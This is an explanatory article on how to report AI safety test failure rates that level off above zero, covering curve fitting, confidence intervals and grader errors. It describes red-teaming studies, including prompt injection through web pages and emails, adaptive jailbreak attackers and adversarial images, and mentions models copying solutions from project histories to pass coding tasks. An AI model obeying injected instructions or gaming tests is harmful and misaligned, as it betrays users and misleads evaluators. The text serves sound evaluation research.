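# Reporting AI safety test results when failure rates fall but may never reach zero

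## What does it mean for a failure rate to level off above zero?

AI safety evaluations measure how often an AI system does something it should not, such as explaining how to build a weapon, leaking a password, or obeying a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. In many of these tests, the failure rate falls as testers give the system more of something, such as time to think or examples to learn from. The rate may approach zero, or it may level off somewhere above zero. These two curves can look almost the same over the range that is practical to test, but they call for different decisions about the system.

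### What a failure rate counts

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines a trial as one attempt by the system at one test case. A grader, which may be a person, code or another AI model, scores the attempt. The failure rate is the share of trials in which the system does what the test counts as wrong, so 20 failures in 1,000 trials is a rate of 2%. Language models give different answers to the same input on different runs, so NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends several trials per test item.

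It is easy to lose track of what counts as a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the published description of Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, for a total of 1,640. It reported that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four prompts, or 1.2% of them. But users receive responses, so the rate per response matters too. An outsider cannot work out that rate because Anthropic did not publish how many responses were bad.

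Kaur also points out that a failure rate depends on both the model and how the testers try to provoke the failure, what kind of attacker they assume, how they sample and how they score. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers will raise the rate even if the model has not changed.

A measured failure rate also depends on which inputs went into the test. Testers draw their cases from a mix of inputs called the test distribution, which may differ a good deal from the mix in real use. Even when the two match, a score can be read in two ways. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to account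 for chance in which questions made it into the test. Neither measure covers questions of a different kind. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the failures come from inputs that the test almost never samples but users constantly enter. A test with no failures then sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

### Whose resource is on the axis?

The resource is the quantity on the horizontal axis. The defender, whoever builds or runs the system, controls some resources, such as thinking time, training data, model size, and extra filters on inputs and outputs. The attacker controls others, such as the number of attempts and the computing power used to optimise each one. When an attacker is trying to cause the failure, the failure rate is also called the attack success rate.

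The attack success rate usually falls with more thinking time and rises with more attempts. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. It succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time, but it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials. An attacker needs only one success, and an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds is called success within k attempts.

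A claim that the failure rate falls to some level is incomplete unless it specifies the resources the attacker can use. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker's resources and the model's thinking time for two early OpenAI reasoning models. They reported that attack success "tends to zero" in many cases as thinking time increases, with important exceptions.

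### Three shapes of curve

A floor is a level above zero at which a failure rate stops falling, no matter how much of the resource the defender adds. Most of what follows uses three formulas, in which x is the amount of the resource and a sets the height of the curve.

- Exponential decay, a·e^(−kx): *adding* a fixed amount of the resource always divides the failure rate by the same factor.
- A power law, a·x^(−b): *multiplying* the resource by a fixed factor always divides the failure rate by the same factor. The number b is the exponent, and it sets how fast the rate falls.
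- A power law with a floor, c + a·x^(−b): the part above c shrinks as a power law, and c itself stays.

With invented constants that start all three curves at about 20%, they run as follows.

| Resource x | Exponential: 22%·e^(−0.1x) | Power law: 20%·x^(−0.5) | Power law with a floor: 1% + 19%·x^(−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
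| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.63% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.20% | 1.2% |

The exponential curve and the plain power law both tend to zero, meaning that some finite amount of the resource brings the failure rate below any target above zero. In practice they fall very differently. The exponential curve is the highest of the three at ten units but almost zero at a hundred. At ten units, the power law is less than one percentage point below the curve with the floor, and at ten thousand it is one sixth as high.

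When retries are independent, the chance of failure falls exponentially. If a system solves a problem with probability p on each try, and a reliable check picks out a correct answer, the chance that all K tries fail is (1 − p)^K. Zhao (2026) derives this formula in *From Approximation to Emergence*, in a chapter on test-time computation. With p at one half, nine tries leave a failure chance of 0.2%. The average failure rate across a whole test set can fall more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average of many exponential curves follows a power law if the set contains enough very hard problems. For instance, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unsolved after K tries is 1/(K + 1), which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. The easy problems are solved within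 a few tries, so most of the remaining failures come from a few very hard ones. Those belong to the tail, meaning the rare inputs or outputs with the highest chance of failure or the worst consequences.

When error falls towards a floor as a power law with exponent b, halving the part above the floor requires the resource to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b), according to Zhao and Ren (2026) in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. That is a factor of 4 when b is 0.5 and about 1,000 when b is 0.1. They also stress that a single exponent describes a model family only over the range where it was fitted.

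*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports error curves that level off above zero. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags problems such as harmful requests. Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random pair of examples, one bad and one good, the wrong way round, so pure guessing gives 0.5. This error behaves like a failure rate per trial, though it isn't quite one. They trained probes to tell false statements from true ones on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Every curve flattened as the number of examples grew. The error ended at 0.18 for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and at 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion.

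More labels would barely have helped the small model, but each doubling of model size lowered the floor by about 14%. A floor is therefore the limit of what adding one resource can achieve while everything else is held fixed, and changing something else can move it. Wu and Wei fitted a plain power law to error against model size, with an exponent of 0.22, which implies that halving the error takes a model roughly 23 times as large. They saw no floor between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, but one could still appear in larger models.

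### Intervals and extrapolation

If a test produces 20 failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate may be somewhat above or below 2%, because another 1,000 trials would probably produce a different count, such as 17 or 24. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 20 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval is about 1.2% to 3.1%. Often only the upper bound matters, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the observations at the stated confidence level.

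The interval allows for luck in sampling, at the settings and on the kind of input that the testers used. Any claim about resource levels or numbers of trials beyond those tested is extrapolation and needs its own evidence. Wu and Wei tested their extrapolations by fitting their laws on the smaller models of a family and predicting the error for the next size up. Their predictions came within 0.02 of the measured value in 72% of cases. That is a good record for planning how many labels to buy, but it is less reassuring near the bottom of the curve, where 0.02 is more than a third of an error of 0.056. The next size up is also only a short extrapolation, and Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with distance from the data.

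### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who look at a falling curve tend to slide between four statements:

- The failure rate fell over the tested range.
- It will keep falling as the resource grows.
- It tends to zero.
- The system is safe.

An invented company has an assistant that reads customers' email. Each test email contains a hidden instruction to forward private files, and obeying it counts as a failure. The company runs 2,000 trials at each setting. With 1,000 tokens of thinking (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), the assistant fails 160 times, or 8%. With 16,000 tokens, it fails 40 times, or 2%. The confidence intervals are roughly 7% to 9% and 1.4% to 2.7%, which do not overlap, so the failure rate on these emails fell over the tested range.

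Predicting whether the failure rate will keep falling requires extrapolation. Longer thinking might stop lowering the rate at 20,000 tokens, or start raising it, and the first two results don't rule this out. The company runs another round at 64,000 tokens and counts 24 failures, or 1.2%. It now has evidence that the rate falls further by 64,000 tokens, but it still has no evidence about the rate at a million.

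A rate can also keep falling forever without tending to zero. With x in thousands of tokens, the company's three results fit the power law 8%·x^(−0.5), which predicts 1.0% at 64,000 tokens. They also fit 0.5% + 7.5%·x^(−0.58), which predicts 1.2% at that length and never drops below 0.5%. The interval around the last result, about 0.8% to 1.8%, contains both predictions. To say that the rate tends to zero, the company would need evidence against a floor, and another lower result would not provide it.

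Even if the failure rate tends to zero as thinking time increases, the assistant may not be safe in use. Customers will use it at the thinking time that the company is willing to pay for, where the rate may still be above zero. Real attackers will write emails that nobody on the test team thought of, and some will use adaptive attacks, which they design or optimise against the particular defence. The company also has to know how much harm a failure does, which the curve doesn't show, since a forwarded file may be a lunch menu or a client's medical history. A system whose failure rate levels off at 0.5% may still be safe enough for its purpose if the failures are mild, or if a second safeguard catches them.

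### Why the difference matters for a release

Suppose the company has promised not to release the assistant until the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the plain power law is right, the company can reach that target by giving the assistant 6.4 million tokens of thinking per email, which is possible but extremely expensive today. If the curve has a floor at 0.5%, no amount of thinking will meet the target, and the company should spend the money on something else, perhaps a block on outgoing attachments.

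Kaur weighs the loss from releasing a system that is too risky against the loss from needlessly delaying one that is acceptable. The developer should release when the probability that the system is too risky, times the loss from releasing it, is no larger than the probability that it is acceptable, times the loss from delaying it. If a bad release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, the odds that the system is acceptable must be at least 100 to 1. An evaluator who reports that the failure rate "tends to zero", when it only fell over the tested range, inflates those odds, and the company releases too early.

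A report can overstate danger as easily as safety, by concluding from a flat stretch at the end of a curve that the failure rate will never reach zero. According to *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a plateau in the data applies only to one task, one resource and one range of budgets, and may come from a temporary bottleneck in data or training. A floor estimated by fitting a curve is no more reliable, since *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) shows that the fit can return a floor above zero when the true floor is zero. The invented company's results support neither the claim that longer thinking solves the problem nor the claim that the assistant can never be made safe.

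Kaur uses a calculation to reject the stronger claim, made by some critics, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 independent trials without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the same result raises those odds by less than 3%.

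## Why do some failure rates stop falling?

A failure rate levels off when more of a resource, such as thinking time or training data, does not remove the remaining failures. Those failures may be real, because the system cannot handle some cases. They may also come from the test, if some questions have no right answer or the grader marks good answers as bad. The curve looks the same either way. A developer who confuses the two will either spend money trying to fix a system that already works or blame the test for a fault in the system.

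### Rules that leave room for argument

Unclear rules may explain the main exception Zaremba and colleagues found in their January 2025 study of o1-preview and o1-mini. The defender's resource was the computing power the model used to reason before answering. Depending on the attack, the attacker's resource was the length of the hostile text, the number of attempts, the number of optimisation steps or the number of hostile instructions in a web page. The researchers did not train the models against any of these attacks.

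Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to add, multiply or solve a competition problem while ignoring a marked passage the attacker wrote. The attacker won if the model gave the correct answer plus one, seven times the correct answer, or 42. In a browsing task, the attacker won if the model output a particular word after reading a doctored web page.

On the arithmetic tasks, more thinking drove the success rate of attacks using long hostile text towards zero at every fixed length. On the browsing task, the attack success rate reached zero in most settings. A few curves rose before they fell, probably because the attack sought seven times the correct answer, which a model can return only if it can solve the problem. The models were less robust against an attacker who could optimise inputs with full access to their parameters, which ordinary users do not have.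 With enough of those inputs, the attack still often worked at the thinking times tested.

For the misuse prompts, by contrast, the researchers found little evidence that longer thinking helped. These prompts are requests that a model should refuse, taken from the public test set StrongREJECT. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts at each topic and learned from its failures. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking time.

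The researchers blame the plateau on a mismatch between the grader and the rules the models had learned. Many of the prompts ask for information with both harmful and harmless uses. The attacker could find a context in which OpenAI's rules allowed an answer, but the grader compared that answer with the original harmful request and counted it as a failure. In one flagged sample from a related test, the model had given general information about academic plagiarism, and the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. Even human graders often disagreed about such answers, whereas the human and automated grades matched perfectly on the browsing task.

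If this explanation is right, longer thinking cannot lower the rate, since a model that reasons perfectly about the rules will still give an answer they permit. The explanation also suits the developer, because it blames the grader instead of the model. One other result supports it. When the researchers applied 35 known attacks to 60 prompts chosen because they broke OpenAI's policies, robustness rose almost steadily with thinking time. But those attacks, unlike the automated attacker, did not adapt to the model, so clearer rules may not be the only reason robustness rose. Counting how many successful attacks produced answers that broke OpenAI's own rules would settle the question.

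Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked on the other four, and counted how many still worked.

| Thinking level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
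| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest thinking time doubled the attackers' work. It also nearly halved the share of prompts that carried over, but almost all of that drop came by level 3. At the last three levels, 17, 16 and 15 of 80 prompts carried over, and the 95% interval for the last figure is about 11% to 29%. These results fit a floor near 20% as well as they fit a rate that is still falling.

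The o1 models are long out of date, and later work has qualified the result. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer thinking can also protect smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could see the reasoning steps, more thinking consistently made the models less robust.

### Test items that nobody could get right

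Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, traced a floor in the failure rate to faulty test items. They used CIFAR-10, an old and simple benchmark of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change every pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to make a classifier name the wrong class. At the time, classifiers could recognise nearly all the unaltered photographs, but the best robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still gets right under attack, was 71%.

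To find out whether scale would close the gap, the researchers trained classifiers of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. One of the laws that they fitted has this form when the training images are perfect:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. When loss is converted into accuracy, the fit levels off near 90%, so the failure rate has a floor of about 10% even with unlimited scale. Lower-quality images raise the floor, with E rising from 0.48 for perfect images to 0.56 for one of the actual synthetic sets. An alternative formula gave 0.52 and 0.55, so the floor also depends on the choice of formula.

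Three of the researchers then classified the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best model had got wrong. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy across all 10,000 was 90.46%, very close to the fitted limit. The attack had made the original object unrecognisable in some images and had turned others into convincing pictures of something else. The team used these three sets of answers and GPT-4's to class 727 images as invalid.

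Removing the invalid images raised estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, but raised the model's accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%. Invalid images can therefore explain most of the floor that the law predicts, but only a small part of the model's 26% failure rate. The agreement between the human score and the fitted limit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the human score came from three raters on the research team, and the attack had tuned the images to fool one model.

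The model's 73.71% was a new record, and training it took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the day. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this task, still ranked the model first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first in June. A rival entry scored 75.28% on the standard attacks but only 73.10% under a stronger attack.

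Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble more recently. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, consisting of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so flawed tests could account for most of the 19% of problems that the best model still fails.

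The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI also withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro, the successor, after finding flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks. Flawed test items can also hide failures, as when some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

### Graders that raise false alarms

Even with perfect questions, a test has a floor if the grader sometimes flags acceptable answers. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Let p be the true failure rate. Real failures that the grader catches make up p·sensitivity of all trials. Acceptable answers make up 1 − p of all trials, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − specificity of them. Adding the two gives:

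observed rate = p·sensitivity + (1 − p)·(1 − specificity)

If p is zero, the first term vanishes and the observed rate equals 1 − specificity. A grader with a specificity of 99.5% therefore reports 0.5% failures for a system that never fails. With a sensitivity of 90%, the same grader gives these results:

| True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% |
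| 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 0 | 0.50% |

If the true failure rate falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the observed rate falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a test of a few thousand trials cannot detect a change that small. The hypothetical company with the email assistant counted 24 failures in 2,000 trials at its longest thinking time, and with this grader, about ten of them would be false alarms.

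Real graders can be much worse. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests, includes a human check of 500 graded answers. The automated grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers, but it flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86%. At that rate, it would report a failure rate of nearly 14% for a system that never failed. In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as advice on prevention.

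False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable answers, independently each time, an attacker whose hundred attempts all fail still has a 39% chance of at least one being recorded as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels on 6,442 samples. It found that false alarms accounted for a disproportionate share of the reported success of popular attacks that make many attempts.

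If testers know the grader's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) restates for AI graders. Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both that sample and the test.

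When a grader's false-alarm rate is near zero, the confidence interval is wide compared with the rate. If the grader flags five of 1,000 answers that people labeled acceptable, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The failures behind an observed rate of 0.6% could then all be false alarms, or most of them could be real.

The correction can also distort comparisons. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that if a grader is more accurate on one model than on another, correcting both models' results with the same error rates can rank the models in the wrong order. The same could happen with two points on one curve if longer thinking changes how a model writes its answers.

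A grader that misses failures can instead hide a floor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which the automated grader reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction could not reveal these defects, because an observed rate of zero always gives an estimate of zero or less.

### Cases that the resource does not help

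Now suppose that the questions and the grader are sound, but a share h of the test cases defeats the system no matter how much of the resource it has. On the other cases, the failure rate is g(x), which tends to zero as the resource x grows. The overall failure rate is:

h + (1 − h)·g(x)

If h is 2% and g(x) is 20%·x^(−0.5), the overall failure rate is 21.6% at one unit of the resource, 4.0% at 100 units and 2.2% at 10,000 units. At 10,000 units, nine in ten failures come from the cases that the resource does not help.

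Attacked images may be a case where the failure rate stops falling as thinking time grows. The OpenAI study included photographs that researchers had altered to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. With more thinking time, the attack success rate against a version of o1 that could read images fell only from 46% to 39%. The set has 200 images, so that is about 14 fewer successful attacks, and the rate might have fallen further with more thinking than OpenAI tried. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why the drop was so small.

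One hypothesis, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, is that thinking time helps a model more when its training data contained things similar to the parts of the attacked input. A model that never learned to interpret altered pictures has little to reason about, however long it thinks, and may also fail to apply an instruction to ignore the attack.

They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that reads images. One had no training against attacks, one had light training and one had heavy training. On the altered photographs, step-by-step reasoning cut the failure rate as follows:

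| Training against attacks | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 55.5% |
| Light | 44% | 34.5% |
| Heavy | 38% | 27% |

Only the two trained versions passed the researchers' test of statistical significance. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the gains were 13, 19 and 22 images, and a significant gain for one model and a non-significant gain for another do not show that the gains differ.

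Another of their experiments gives clearer support. An attacker with full access to the model altered images step by step, and the researchers repeated a protective instruction in the prompt up to five times. Against the strongest attack, five repetitions raised the average number of steps needed to break the model from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained version and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained version. However, repeating an instruction is only a rough stand-in for thinking longer.

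Larger models had the same problem. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, got 27.0% of the altered photographs right without reasoning and 27.5% with it. The researchers also gave InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, thousands of tokens for thinking, but its robustness improved significantly only after they hardened the component that processes images.

If the hypothesis is correct, more thinking does not change h, but training against similar attacks lowers it. That training may also make the model worse at recognising unaltered photographs. Without reasoning, the untrained LLaVA recognised 69.5% of them, and the heavily trained version 62%. McDonald and colleagues worked mostly with small models, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is unknown.

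### A slow decline that looks like a floor

Sometimes the resource does help with the hard cases, but so slowly that the curve looks flat. Take a failure rate of 0.1·x^(−1) + 0.002·x^(−0.05), in which the first term describes the easy cases and the second the hard ones:

| Resource x | Easy cases | Hard cases | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
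| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The first thousandfold increase in the resource divides the failure rate by 67, and the next divides it by 1.5. Both terms tend to zero, so the failure rate has no floor above zero, but someone who saw only these results might report one near 0.1%. Halving the slow term takes about a million times as much of the resource, and reducing the total failure rate to 0.01% would take about 10^26 units.

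For a developer with a fixed budget, it may not matter whether a failure rate has a true floor or just falls very slowly, because it won't reach 0.01% either way. On CIFAR-10, for example, invalid images would eventually limit robust accuracy to about 90%, but progress is so slow that the best model is still 16 percentage points below that limit.

### How to tell a bad test from a failing system

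A floor in the system and a floor in the measurement produce the same curve, so testers have to read the failures to tell which one they have. They can give the failures that remain at the highest resource level to reviewers who do not know the grader's verdicts. The reviewers check that each question has a right answer under the written rules, and then judge whether the system's response was wrong. If almost no failures survive the review, the floor was in the measurement. Any that survive are real failures of the system, whether they come from a true floor or a slow decline. The review takes little work when failure rates are low, and the email company would have only 24 cases to read.

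In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed fifteen older benchmarks, including tests of school maths and reading comprehension. They gave the questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, bad questions and wrong answer keys caused more than half of the failures. Many people had assumed that the last few percent of failures on such tests were just labelling mistakes.

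The rest of the failures were real. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, every leading model of January 2025 got at least one question wrong. One question described someone stirring coffee with a pen and asked whether the pen or the coffee "got full of ink". Most of those models answered it incorrectly.

Reviewing only the failures makes a system look better than it is, because it removes the false alarms but leaves the missed failures uncounted. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which would overlook a bad question if every model's answer happened to match the answer key. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of passes, mixed with the failures so that they cannot tell which is which.

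Testers can also change one part of the set-up at a time. If they regrade the same responses with a different grader and the floor moves, the difference comes from the grading. If they retrain the system but keep the same questions and grader, as McDonald and colleagues did with InternVL, a drop in the floor suggests that at least part of it came from the system.

Evaluators can also run the grader on responses that people have already confirmed as acceptable. The share it flags directly estimates the measurement floor, provided the responses resemble those in the test. Bare refusals would be too easy to grade. The false alarms in the *SARSteer* check all came from refusals that included a harmless explanation.

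When reviewers disagree because the rules are unclear, as they did over OpenAI's misuse prompts, none of these checks gives a true failure rate. The developer first has to decide what the system should have done.

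## Can test data show whether a curve is heading for zero?

No test can show that a failure rate tends to zero. Test data can only put an upper limit on the floor. That limit is usually weak, because a curve with a floor and a curve without one predict almost the same counts until the failure rate has fallen close to the floor.

### Fitting a floor to counts

The usual formula is the power law with a floor, c + a·x^(−b), in which c is the floor. At each level of the resource x, testers run n trials and count k failures. Any guess at the three constants gives a predicted failure rate p at each level. The binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses, then gives the probability of the count that the testers saw. Apart from a term that does not depend on the guess, the logarithm of that probability is:

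k·ln(p) + (n − k)·ln(1 − p)

The sum of this quantity over all the levels is the log-likelihood. A computer searches for the values of c, a and b that maximize the sum, with c kept at zero or above. This method is better than drawing a line through the percentages because it gives a rate based on three failures much less weight than one based on 300. It can also use a level with no failures, which can't be shown on a logarithmic plot. The method assumes independent trials, so repeated runs on the same few prompts will make the result look more certain than it is.

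The testers also need to measure more levels than the formula has constants. The invented email company measured its assistant at three thinking times. A formula with three constants can pass through all three results, leaving no data to test it against.

### Two curves that agree until the data run out

Take two curves, one without a floor and one with a floor at 1%:

- Curve A: 30%·x^(−0.5)
- Curve B: 1% + 29%·x^(−0.55)

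The testers run 1,000 trials at each of five levels between x = 1 and x = 100. The table gives the number of failures each curve predicts. The last column shows the gap between the predictions divided by the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the count.

| Resource x | Failures, curve A | Failures, curve B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
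| 3.2 | 169 | 164 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 95 | 92 | 0.3 |
| 32 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 33 | 0.6 |

Within the range of the data, the curves never differ by more than 0.6 standard errors, so 5,000 trials are too few to distinguish them. Beyond that range, they diverge. At x = 10,000, the failure rate is 0.30% on curve A and 1.18% on curve B, about four times as high. At x = 1,000,000, the rates are 0.03% and 1.01%, a factor of 34.

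The curves agree over the tested range because a steeper exponent can make up for a floor. Curve A has an exponent of 0.5 everywhere. A curve with a floor has an effective exponent, or how steeply it falls on logarithmic axes, of b·(1 − c/p), which shrinks as the failure rate p approaches the floor c. For curve B, it starts at 0.53 and drops to 0.38 at x = 100. Curve B therefore falls slightly faster than curve A at first and slightly more slowly later, and both end near 3%.

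The falling part of a curve equals the floor when x = (a/c)^(1/b). With the a and b of curve A, this happens at x = 900 for a floor of 1% and at x = 90,000 for a floor of 0.1%. Testers who stop at x = 100 are trying to detect a floor that accounts for less than a third of the failures they count.

### The interval for the floor

A profile interval shows how much the floor, c, can vary. To compute it, the testers fix c at some value, find the a and b that fit best, and record the misfit, which is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best overall fit. They repeat this for many values of c. The 95% interval contains every c with a misfit below about 3.84.

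If the testers count exactly what curve A predicts, namely 300, 169, 95, 53 and 30 failures, the results are:

| Floor c | Best a | Best b | Misfit | Forecast at x = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 29.3% | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 28.6% | 0.61 | 2.5 | 2.1% |
| 2.5% | 28.2% | 0.64 | 4.1 | 2.6% |

The best estimate of the floor is zero, but the interval runs from 0 to about 2.4%, which is four fifths of the lowest failure rate the testers measured. A report that gave only the best estimate would correctly say that the data show no floor, but readers would probably take that to mean the failure rate tends to zero.

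Studies of large language models have the same problem when they fit formulas of this kind to a model's loss to plan training runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) developed a search method that finds every combination of constants that fits nearly as well as the best one. On artificial data, the near-best combinations of floor, height and exponent formed a long, curved strip. In another artificial example, two curves fitted the data to within 1% of the best achievable score, but at 300 times the tested range they differed by a factor of 75 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss.

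They also looked for curves that fitted four real datasets at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure. The curves' estimates of the computing power needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best achievable score by 2% to 180%. A 1% tolerance is also arbitrary and does not correspond to a confidence level. The profile interval is better in this respect because its cut-off depends on how noisy the counts are.

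Published confidence intervals can be far too narrow. The best-known case is Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and training data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read the data off the study's plots and refitted its formula. They calculated that intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, while the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The team's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

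*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and got an interval for one exponent about 0.045 wide, compared with a published width of about 0.001. It also offers an innocent explanation. Researchers often estimate an interval with a bootstrap, in which they draw many random resamples of the data and refit the curve to each. If every refit starts from the original solution, the program may stay close to it, making the constants look more certain than they are. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) starts its refits this way for its intervals, including those for the floor. This is harmless if the program reaches the best fit every time, but readers can't tell from the interval whether it did.

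### Repeating the experiment

The most direct way to find out how far to trust a fitted floor is to repeat the whole experiment. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, did this with small language models of 4 to 34 million parameters, comparing independent fits that were each based on 128 training runs. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied greatly. The long-range forecasts did too, because far enough out, a forecast is little more than the estimated floor. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a fitted floor is unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten.

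Such a floor can reverse a decision. The same team compared pre-norm and post-norm, two ways of arranging a language model's layers, and pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested. When they gave each design its own floor, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm appeared to do better at some larger size. When they made both designs share one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm, partly because the curves are most reliable near the data.

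An earlier paper, *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), ran into the same difficulty when forecasting a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another. It calls the floor "a fundamentally difficult quantity to estimate" and gives bad floor estimates as the likely reason some forecasts fail when extended more than 20 times beyond the fitted range.

### The floors fitted to safety probes

In their study of safety probes, Wu and Wei give a floor estimate with a clearly stated range. They had found that a probe's error flattens at a lower level when the model is larger. They then asked whether any error would remain if model size and the number of labels both grew without limit, and fitted two formulas with a floor to the results for the Qwen2.5 family.

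On five of the six tasks, the fitted floor was zero under both formulas. On the sixth, judging whether content violates a policy, it was 0.002 under one formula. Most of the 90% bootstrap intervals contained only zero, but one reached 0.023 on the policy task and another 0.033 on prompt injection, where a harmful request is hidden in a document. Wu and Wei say that no fitted floor exceeds 0.002, and they limit this claim to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and up to a million labels.

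The interval for prompt injection is more informative than the zeros. Wu and Wei's law gives the largest model an error of about 0.041 on that task, so a floor of 0.033 would account for most of the error. The intervals containing only zero probably overstate what the data can show, because a bootstrap is unreliable when the estimate sits at the edge of the allowed range, as zero does here. The lowest error on the truth task was 0.056, so ruling out a small floor there depends heavily on the formula being right.

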